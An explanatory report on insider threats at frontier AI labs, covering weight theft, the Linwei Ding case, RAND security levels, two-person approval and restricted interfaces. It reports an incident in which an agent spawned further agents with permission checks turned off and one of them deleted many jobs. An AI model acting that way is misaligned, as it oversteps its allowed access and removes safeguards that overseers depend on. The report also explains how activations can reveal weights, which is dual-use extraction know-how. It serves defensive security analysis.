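# Reducing insider threats at AI labs without driving away researchers

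## What can one employee take from an AI lab?

An insider threat is the risk that a person with authorised access harms an organisation, whether deliberately, under pressure or by mistake. Banks, armies and chipmakers have long faced this risk. It takes an unusual form at frontier AI labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that build the most capable AI models) because so much of the value of their work is in a few files and in what their researchers know. Insiders can already enter the building, and reading confidential material is part of their job.

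### Weights and insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a mathematical structure, called the model's architecture, and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it to improve the output. The finished weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it.

That file costs far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, studied how labs could protect their weights and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy about 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are several model generations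 old, but the gap between training and running costs is why a thief would want the weights. Someone with a stolen copy pays only to run the model, not for the computing power, data and talent needed to create it.

A lab also can't supervise a stolen copy of its model. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained that a lab can monitor what customers ask of a model only when it runs on the lab's own servers. A lab can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove the refusals with further training. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears. Nevo answered that it partly does for a country trying to keep up economically, although the theft might still bring years of advantage. But the model remains just as useful to someone who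 wants to do a terrible thing that it makes possible, even if a better model exists elsewhere a few months later.

A lab can more easily notice someone transferring frontier weights than taking a document, because the weights run to terabytes and the lab knows where they are stored. RAND also observed that most people who use a model at work don't need to read the whole weight file.

An algorithmic insight is a method or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems and that a person can carry in their head. It might be a change to the architecture, a better way to prepare data, or the knowledge that an expensive approach failed. RAND noted that a model's architecture is far smaller than its weights, can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and is needed by many more people for their work than the weights are. RAND therefore concentrated on weights in 2024 and took up insights in a separate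 report in 2026. Stolen weights give a rival one finished model, which becomes outdated. A lab can't lock away an insight that exists only in someone's memory, and that insight helps a rival build its next model if the rival has the computing power and data to use it.

Source code, chip designs and internal specifications fall between the two. They are written down, so a lab can at least log who opens them, but they are small enough for an employee to take a few pages at a time. The best public evidence on insider theft in AI concerns this category.

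### Who the insider might be

Money is the most familiar motive. An October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint describes the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee. Prosecutors said at trial that he passed private information about critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury found him guilty in 2022, and he received 42 months in prison. He was also an agent of a state. Some agents are planted, meaning they apply for the job in order to steal, while others take the job honestly and are recruited later. A background check at hiring is nearly useless against a recruited agent, who hasn't yet started working for anyone else.

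Even loyal employees can be coerced. Someone whose family a foreign government can reach, or whose private life a blackmailer has learned about, may hand over files unwillingly. Disgruntled employees want to hurt the company or a manager, and may leak or sabotage even when nobody is paying them. Careless employees can cause harm without meaning to. Nevo gives the example of a $180 USB cable with a hidden device inside that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. Nevo was ready to guarantee that if someone left one on a technology company's cable shelf, an employee would plug it in.

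Employees can also take secrets with them when they change jobs. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chipmaker Broadcom, took trade secrets shortly before leaving and consulted them at a start-up based in China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced to eight months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. AI researchers often move between rival labs, and some of these moves lead to lawsuits. Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees brought confidential files with them, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI.

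An insider can misuse a model without taking a copy. Labs keep models in-house for months before release, sometimes in versions that have not yet gone through safety training. An employee with access to such a model could use it to find security holes in other people's software, or pass its answers to an outsider. A system that looks for large transfers would not detect this, because no large file crosses the network. The harm is more limited than with theft, because the lab can stop it by closing the employee's account but cannot recall a stolen copy.

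These possibilities matter more when more people have access. Nevo illustrates this with a chief executive who can name 50 employees and be 98% sure that each one would not steal the weights, though Nevo doubts that any chief executive could. If all 50 can read the full file, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. In general, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the confidence in each person and *n* is the number of people with access.

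The 98% figure is a guess, and the formula assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. If the doubts are linked, for example because they all stem from one weak hiring process, the chance of at least one leak is lower. But the number of readers still matters under much more favorable assumptions. At 99.9% confidence per person, the chance of a leak is about 5% with 50 readers and about 39% with 500.

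### Where insiders fall on RAND's scale

RAND sorts protection into five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a lab at that level can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take whatever opportunity offers.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state cyber agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same states.

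Insiders appear by name at SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. That level fits an employee who acts alone or for a criminal group. An intelligence service can give an employee money, training and technical tools, and can use the insider alongside a hacking operation from outside. Defending against that combination requires SL4 or SL5. The scale is a structured summary of expert judgement, not a measurement. Of the 32 people RAND's team interviewed for it, 14 were senior staff from frontier AI companies and only two were specialists in insider threats.

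### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that made graphics chips run efficiently in its supercomputing data centres, where it trains its AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about those data centres. Most of what the public knows about the next four years comes from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which is the prosecutors' version, though a jury later accepted its central allegations.

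On 21 May 2022 Ding began copying material from Google's files. He pasted it into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. He continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, wrote to him about a post as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and helped Rongshu raise money there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

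Counts of the material taken vary with the unit and the stage of the case. The indictment cites more than 1,000 files, while prosecutors at trial cited more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Justice Department's statement on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), drawing on Reuters, puts the total at around 14,000 pages. The secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

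Google detected only a small part of the copying, and only near the end. On 2 December 2023, it caught Ding, who was again in China, uploading more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google, and he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted every copy. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he signed the affidavit.

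Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google had many controls. According to the indictment, they included guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor login, a data loss prevention system (software that monitors and logs files leaving the network), and analysts who reviewed the records for signs of malice. Google also restricted the documents in question to employees whose duties related to them. Prosecutors had reason to list many controls, since the law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The defence argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of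 Google's employees and contractors. The jury was not persuaded, but both descriptions can be true, because in a company of Google's size a document can relate to the duties of many people.

Restricting the documents to relevant staff reduced the number of people who could steal them, but Ding was one of those staff. He got past the data loss prevention system by passing the material through Apple Notes, according to the Justice Department's account in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. This probably worked because a newly made PDF no longer resembled the file it came from. The network logs recorded the uploads, but nobody pieced them together until 19 months after the first one, and three weeks after Ding had admitted to an investigator that he was moving files to a personal account.

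Google automatically limited the network access of staff who travelled to China. It also had an alarm for "impossible" locations, which compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where their account logged in. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 to make it look as if he was at work. If Ding was logging in from a Chinese address on those days, the scans should have set off the alarm. Oddly, no such alarm appears in the indictment's account of how Google found him out. Google confirmed the badge scans from camera footage after it had already found him out through the investor conference.

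The PDF method would not have worked for model weights, because pasting terabytes of numbers into a note-taking program is impractical. For documents, and even more for insights, the case is a fair guide to what a patient employee with ordinary skills can do.

### What the courts decided

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious offence that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US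 judge*, 2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, with two years of supervised release and restitution of more than $189,000. The sentencing guidelines had recommended six months at most. Mint also reports a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the figure as $2,500. In his August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The theft went undiscovered for a year, so even the August description offers other labs little reassurance.

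The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing the theft convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which it accuses of funding Zhisuan; and three linked firms. MiraclePlus denies having invested (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

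So far, the courts have established that Ding stole to benefit a business, but not that he was a state's agent. Some press reports still say he gave the material to China.

### How outsiders approach staff

Rongshu approached Ding with a job offer by email. The labs prepare their employees for subtler approaches. In one scenario from OpenAI's training, a spy with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground and befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and their small talk drifts towards work. This is a teaching story, not a known incident.

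In the *Journal* article that Mint carries, people who described the sessions said OpenAI's leaders have warned staff that outsiders could offer them money, listen in on them in cafés or try to seduce them. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. OpenAI tells its staff not to wear the company logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. In the story it uses to illustrate the risk of seduction, a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a red-haired woman, and then a young man.

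Training of this kind shows what the labs fear, but it is weak evidence of how often anyone tries it. The article was prompted by the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The employee has so far been charged under a recording statute, but not with espionage.

Estimates of how many spies are already inside are even less reliable. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the reporters that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there", but gave no basis for the ratio. The most widely repeated claim came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that both companies were racing towards superintelligence irresponsibly, and said in a podcast interview that autumn, with 90% confidence, that China already had spies in both.

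Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro"* (2026) reports that Coxon named nobody and said he did not want a witch hunt. He said colleagues discussed the matter internally, sometimes as a joke, and he argued for much stricter checks on staff. He offered no evidence, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, called his claim very irresponsible, according to World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*.

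The number is less outlandish than it sounds, but also less informative. If one employee in 1,300 secretly reports to a foreign government, Nevo's formula gives a 90% chance that a company of 3,000 people employs at least one agent. Nobody outside an intelligence service knows whether one in 1,300 is close to the true rate, and Coxon, who worked on training models and not on security, had no obvious way to know either. Even if he is right, a spy at the company might not have access to the weights. A lab can limit what any one person is able to reach without knowing whether it employs a spy.

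### The people a lab can least afford to lose

Limiting employees' access is hard because the most useful employees often need the most access. The engineers who keep a training run going handle the weights. The researchers who find improvements know the insights because they produced them, and they are better at producing them when they can see what their colleagues have tried. Ding's job at Google required access to many of the documents he took.

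These people are also scarce, and a large share of them come from China, the country that American officials worry about most. According to a count by the think tank MacroPolo, cited in World Journal, 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37% from the United States. Rival labs would hire most of them within days. A researcher who finds the controls insulting or too slow to work under can resign and take years of remembered insights to a competitor, for the most part legally. A lab that tightens its rules to protect its secrets can therefore lose some of them by driving researchers away.

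## How can researchers work on a model without being able to copy it?

Researchers can use a model without having a copy of it. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers run the model and send back only the answer. A lab can set up the same system for its own staff by keeping the weights in secure storage and letting researchers send their experiments to the model. It can also make direct access to the weights rare, short and visible to a colleague.

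### Which jobs need the file itself

In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo said that "most of the work done in the labs would not require direct read access" to a frontier model's full weights. He was responding to the fear that SL5, the strictest of RAND's security levels, would force a whole company to work in sealed rooms. He expected the harshest rules to affect only small groups working directly on the frontier models, though he didn't say how many people that would be. He accepted that most staff would dislike working in such isolation.

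Several kinds of research don't require a copy of the model's weights. Someone who tests a model for dangerous skills needs to see its answers. Someone who designs training data needs to start a training run and see the resulting scores. A safety researcher who retrains a model to refuse more requests needs the system to save the new version, but doesn't need a copy of it. RAND proposed that labs protect weights with "copy-resistant interfaces" for this kind of work, and listed permitted interfaces among its measures for Security Level 3 (SL3).

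Some programs have to read every number in the file, such as the software that loads weights onto chips, compresses them or moves them between data centres. The engineers who write this software rarely need to read the weights personally, except when something breaks, for instance when a saved copy of a half-finished training run is damaged. Storage administrators and some researchers who study the weights themselves also need direct access.

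But an engineer who can change the loading software unobserved can add a line that copies the weights somewhere else, so control over that code amounts to access to the weights. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), therefore paired approval for access to weights with mandatory review of production code. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the result. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's protection standard for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For its most important code repositories, Anthropic now requires extra reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change, and a named team responsible for each critical part.

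### The controls

The first step is to store model weights centrally, because a lab can't guard copies it has lost track of. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes technical rules that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Only laptops that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems that contain weights.

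Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job needs, and only for as long as they need it. Anthropic's 2024 plans included several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. The plans covered training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) as well as weights, so least privilege can also protect some insights that are written down.

Just-in-time access extends the principle of least privilege by limiting how long permissions last. Nobody has standing access to the weights. An employee who needs them requests access for a stated task, and the system revokes it automatically after a set period. In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic called this pattern common at large technology companies and argued that even young labs without big budgets could adopt it.

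A restricted interface is a program that lets researchers use the weights only through operations on an approved list. For anything off the list, a lab can require two-person approval, meaning a second authorised person must agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. The US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified files in 2013. According to AI Frontiers, two authorised people at the agency must now sign off on decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks.

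### Following one request

Suppose an interpretability researcher, someone who studies what happens inside a model, wants to know which internal signals appear when the model gives an answer it has reason to think is false. The researcher needs activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, while the activations change each time. A lab with all of the controls above could handle the request like this:

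1. The researcher logs in from a company laptop with a physical security key. The system looks up the researcher's role, which permits experiments on this model but not reading its file.
2. The researcher submits a job that names the model, 5,000 test sentences, the layer of the model to record, and a calculation to run on the recorded numbers.
3. The interface compares the job with its approved list. Recording activations at layer 40 is on the list, and returning the weights of layer 40 is not. The job needs no human approval.
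4. The interface runs the job on machines inside the secure environment, with credentials of its own that the researcher never sees.
5. The activations stay in storage inside that environment. The researcher analyses them there and takes out a chart, a table or a small detector, up to a size limit.
6. The system logs who ran the job, what it did and how much data left.

The researcher finds a promising signal and wants to inspect the weights that produce it. The interface doesn't allow this, so the researcher has to ask a person. Under the two-party control that Anthropic describes, the employee authenticates with a physical key, writes a justification, and gets authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Ideally, the researcher would get a session on a machine inside the secure environment, with one layer open for reading, rather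 than a download. Anthropic also makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, so a thief has little time to use a stolen login.

If ten researchers ask for the same thing, the lab can write an approved operation that answers their question without showing them the weights, so the next researcher who asks doesn't need approval.

### What an interface still lets through

The fifth step needs its size limit because activations can reveal weights. Much of the work inside a model is multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get a new list, *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has *d* entries, someone who records *x* and *y* for *d* suitably different inputs can put the inputs side by side in a matrix *X* and the outputs in a matrix *Y*, then calculate *W* = *YX*⁻¹. With *d* = 10,000, that requires 10,000 pairs. A model produces one pair for every token it reads, so in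 principle a text the length of a short story could reveal one table, apart from rounding errors.

This method requires a thief to export more data than copying the file would. In the example, the recorded pairs contain 200 million numbers, while the table contains 100 million. A cap on the total amount each researcher exports would therefore limit this method as well as plain copying. A thief could get around a cap on each job by running many small ones.

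AI Frontiers mentions outside researchers who have already extracted parts of one of OpenAI's models just by querying its public interface. Nevo told the same outlet that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. Internal interfaces usually return much richer data than public ones, so labs have more reason to limit how much researchers can take out of them.

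A thief can also partly imitate a model without stealing its weights, by training a smaller model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, requires only ordinary output. In its second risk report, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if it collected about 10,000 or more transcripts and produced a real improvement in areas such as coding or cyber-offence, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A researcher who runs large evaluations could collect that many transcripts in the normal course of work.

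A restricted interface does let a lab cut off access after a breach, as an incident in the same report illustrates. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets programs send requests to a model. The key gave access to several Anthropic models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody had accessed the weights. Two weeks of unsupervised use could do harm, but if the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the copy.

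Least privilege also has to cover AI agents, which now do much of the routine work at these companies. In another incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but an employee who wanted to do damage could give such instructions deliberately. An agent should therefore get only the permissions its task requires, not all of its user's permissions.

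### How much a second person helps

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people can each open the weight file alone, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights. By the formula from the previous section, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If just-in-time access and a good interface reduce the number of people who can open the file alone to 10, the chance falls to about 1%.

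Suppose all 100 people keep their access, but every access requires two people and an honest approver always spots a thief. A theft then needs two dishonest people. The chance that the 100 include at least two is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.5%.

Real approvers are easier to get past, because a thief without an accomplice can still deceive an honest approver with a plausible story. If this works one time in five, the chance that a lone thief among the 100 succeeds is about a fifth of 9.5%, or 1.9%.

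| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 100 people, each able to act alone | 9.5% |
| 10 people, each able to act alone | 1.0% |
| 100 people, theft needs two dishonest ones | 0.5% |
| 100 people, approver fooled one time in five | 1.9% |
| 10 people, approver fooled one time in five | 0.2% |

On these numbers, cutting the list from 100 people to 10 reduces the risk more than adding a fallible approver, and doing both cuts it by a factor of almost fifty. The one-in-five figure is for a single attempt. If a thief can try five times with different stories and nobody follows up the refusals, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A lab should therefore investigate refused requests.

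Approvers are most likely to fail by approving requests without checking them. Suppose the lab handles 200 requests a week, about 10,000 a year. With a 9.5% yearly chance of a thief, approvers would see roughly 100,000 honest requests between thieves, and few people would stay alert through that many. If approvers accept nine in ten dishonest requests, the yearly risk rises back to about 8.6%, only slightly lower than with no second person. A thief who can choose the approver will pick a friend or someone in a hurry. The lab can prevent that by having the system pick the approver from among people who understand the work.

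The 0.5% figure also assumes that one person's dishonesty is independent of another's. But a manager can pressure a junior colleague to approve a request, and an intelligence service that has recruited one employee has a strong reason to recruit or coerce a second who can approve the first one's requests. If it succeeded one time in ten, the yearly risk from pairs would be about 1% instead of 0.5%. For amateurs, the estimate is probably too high, because two would-be thieves have to find each other, and raising the idea with an honest colleague could lead to a police interview.

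The rule also protects employees. A blackmailer gains less from threatening someone who can't open the file alone, and the victim has a truthful reason for not complying.

All of this depends on the approval software being sound. An administrator might be able to switch the rule off, so some designs split the key to the weights mathematically among several people (secret sharing) or run the model in memory that administrators can't read (confidential computing).

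### What the controls cost researchers

If each of the 200 weekly requests takes 15 minutes of staff time in total, the lab spends 50 hours a week on approvals, somewhat more than one full-time job. At a company of 3,000 people, that is about 0.04% of working hours.

Waiting wastes more time. An approver may be asleep, in a meeting or on a plane, and researchers work in short cycles, using each result to choose the next experiment. If the average request sat for two hours and the researcher could do nothing useful meanwhile, the same 200 requests would waste 400 hours a week, equal to ten people working full time. Most researchers would switch to other work while they waited, so the actual loss would be smaller, but they would resent the delays out of proportion to the time lost.

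Measured delays would be more useful than these guesses. In its October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype high-security environments and run workloads in them to test how much the environments reduced productivity, but it gave no figures. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

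The evidence on milder controls is more encouraging, but it is only Anthropic's own judgement. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its ASL-3 safeguards had placed a reasonable burden on its operations. In 2025 it had also judged that the stricter code reviews did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because its own model, Claude, helped review routine changes. The staffing burden can be quantified, with 5.2% of employees working in security or related roles in May 2025, at the low end of the 5–10% that the standard anticipated.

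Labs can reduce the friction by dividing research into three tiers. In the lowest tier, researchers work freely with small models and models whose weights are already public, and they can test and rule out many ideas there. In the middle tier, they work on frontier models through the restricted interface without asking anyone. Only the top tier, where researchers have access to the weights file itself, requires a second person. Anthropic's 2024 plans were similar, with several tiers of compartments for different assets and "user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights".

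Suppose the interface can handle nine of every ten requests that once needed approval. The 50 hours would fall to 5, and the approvers would get 4 requests on a normal working day instead of 40, so they would have time to read them. Tiering is attractive because it saves researchers time and makes the remaining approvals more careful.

An interface is least suited to research that nobody planned for, because it offers only the operations someone has already built, and interpretability researchers in particular keep inventing new ones. Working on small models instead doesn't fully solve this, since the findings don't always hold for large ones. If the tools lag too far behind, researchers will ask for exceptions, which will tend to stay in place after the projects that needed them end. Anthropic's 2025 account listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the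 work still to do. For its interface to last, a lab needs a team that can add an operation for researchers within days.

Anthropic hasn't tried the most complete version either, in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through APIs, without direct access to the raw weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a pilot of this approach among the candidate projects in February. In April the company chose two other projects, the high-security prototype and a method for checking which weights produced a given output.

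### What labs promise and what the law requires

Anthropic used to publish its security commitments as fixed lists of required controls. In February 2026 it dropped the lists, calling them too rigid, and it now publishes goals and grades its own progress. It promises protections at least as rigorous as today's, but does not guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Both of its 2026 risk reports list ten controls on model weights, including two-person approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that the company blacked out caveats on six of the ten in the August report without revealing which six. Labs have good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but these redactions also prevent outsiders from knowing how many exceptions the two-person rule has.

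Other labs make similar promises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches "High" capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Since RAND first aims to stop insiders at SL3, a model in the SL2 group could meet the recommendation without strong protection against its own developers.

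In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together a generic lab's control structure from the three companies' published frameworks and other public documents. They found that the documents describe access controls in some detail but never identify who writes the access policy. They accept that labs may have such an owner internally and not disclose it. Their main concern was AI systems escaping human control, but the finding applies equally to employees. An approval system can enforce only the list it is given. If that list grows by a few names a month, each addition can look reasonable while the total creeps from 10 back towards 100.

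The law mostly requires labs to publish their plans. According to Anthropic's February post, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53, the most relevant to American labs, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties, and to follow what they publish. It doesn't prescribe two-person approval or any other particular control.

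The EU Code is more detailed. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for them to set a security goal that covers insider threats, to let as few people as possible access unreleased weights without going through a hardened interface, and to review access rights regularly.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A lab whose model was stolen without such harm might not have to report the theft to the state under that heading. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition that would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone had yet been harmed.

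### The dispute over "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic applies a two-person rule to every employee who asks for access to the weights, but it does not claim that its ASL-3 security standard would stop those employees from stealing the weights.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard used to exclude only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. On 14 May 2025, the same month ASL-3 first took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The footnote defines "sophisticated" by access, not skill. A basic insider lacks even temporary access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. An engineer who can request access therefore counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill. These exclusions make ASL-3 weaker on insiders than RAND's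 SL3, despite the similar names.

Anthropic has given two reasons for limiting the standard's scope. In the 2025 text, it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, arguing that tests should confirm the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That might be true of a major intelligence service, but the argument doesn't cover an engineer who sells the weights to a terrorist group. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take more security investment than it had achieved so far.

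The public argument was about who counts as an insider. ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams. In the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic argued that this has to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run Claude in their own data centres. The critic reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, people with physical access to the machines could probably carry it out, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The critic thought this unlikely to happen, putting the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%.

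An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 amendment had put this threat out of scope, since people at partner companies with authorised access are insiders too. The critic answered that almost every reader takes "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that the wider reading would put some 2,000 to 3,000 people out of scope, rather than the 50 to 100 readers would expect. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to people with access to systems that *process* weights, a much larger group, and the employee could not explain why Anthropic had worded it that way.

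The critic had the better case on the wording, but the employee made a fair point about the danger. For the models of that time, the main worry was individuals and small terrorist groups, and executives at the partners seemed unlikely to back such a theft. This argument is weaker when the thief is a single employee, at a partner or at Anthropic, acting against the company's wishes.

The employee offered to press for clearer language in the next version. The February 2026 report still bases the exclusion on access to the systems that process weights, not on permission to use the weights. Anthropic kept the exclusion in August and added that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

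## Does federated learning keep any one person from holding the whole model?

Even with strict access controls, some engineers and administrators at a lab can reach a complete copy of the weights. One common suggestion for fixing this is federated learning, which trains one model across several data holders, who share model updates but keep their data. In the standard method, each participant receives the whole model, although the name suggests that each holds only a piece.

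Federated learning spreads out the training data. It has a different aim from federated access, which divides the power to read or use the model among several people, teams or sites so that none of them has all of it. Some designs achieve federated access, but their inventors mostly designed them for strangers on the internet, not colleagues at one company.

### What each participant receives

Google's researchers developed federated learning for phones. A keyboard that suggests the next word gets better if it can learn from what people type, but few people would upload their text messages to help. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed leaving the messages on the phones and sending the model to them. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

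1. The server picks some participants at random and sends each of them the current weights.
2. Each participant trains that model for a while on its own data.
3. Each participant sends its new weights back.
4. The server averages the results, giving more influence to participants with more data.

As a formula, the fourth step is

*w*(t+1) = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × *w*ₖ(t+1)

Here *t* counts the rounds, *w*(t+1) is the shared model's weights after the new round, and Σₖ sums over all participants *k*. Participant *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* training examples and sends back its version of the weights, *w*ₖ(t+1).

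Suppose three offices with 100, 300 and 600 examples return values of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 for one weight. The new shared value is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.35. The server does this for every weight in the model, so every office must have had every weight.

Giving each office a different starting model wouldn't solve this, because federated averaging relies on all participants beginning each round with the same complete model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small models to recognise handwritten digits and averaged each pair. The average did better on the full training set than either model alone when both had started from the same weights, but it was bad when they had started from different random weights.

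A lab that used federated learning to train across ten offices would keep each office's data from the others, but it would also create ten more places where an employee could steal the weights.

### Why secure aggregation doesn't change this

The updates that participants send back can reveal their data. In a keyboard model, some weights each correspond to a single word, and training changes them only if the user typed that word. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol to prevent this by showing the server only the sum of all the updates.

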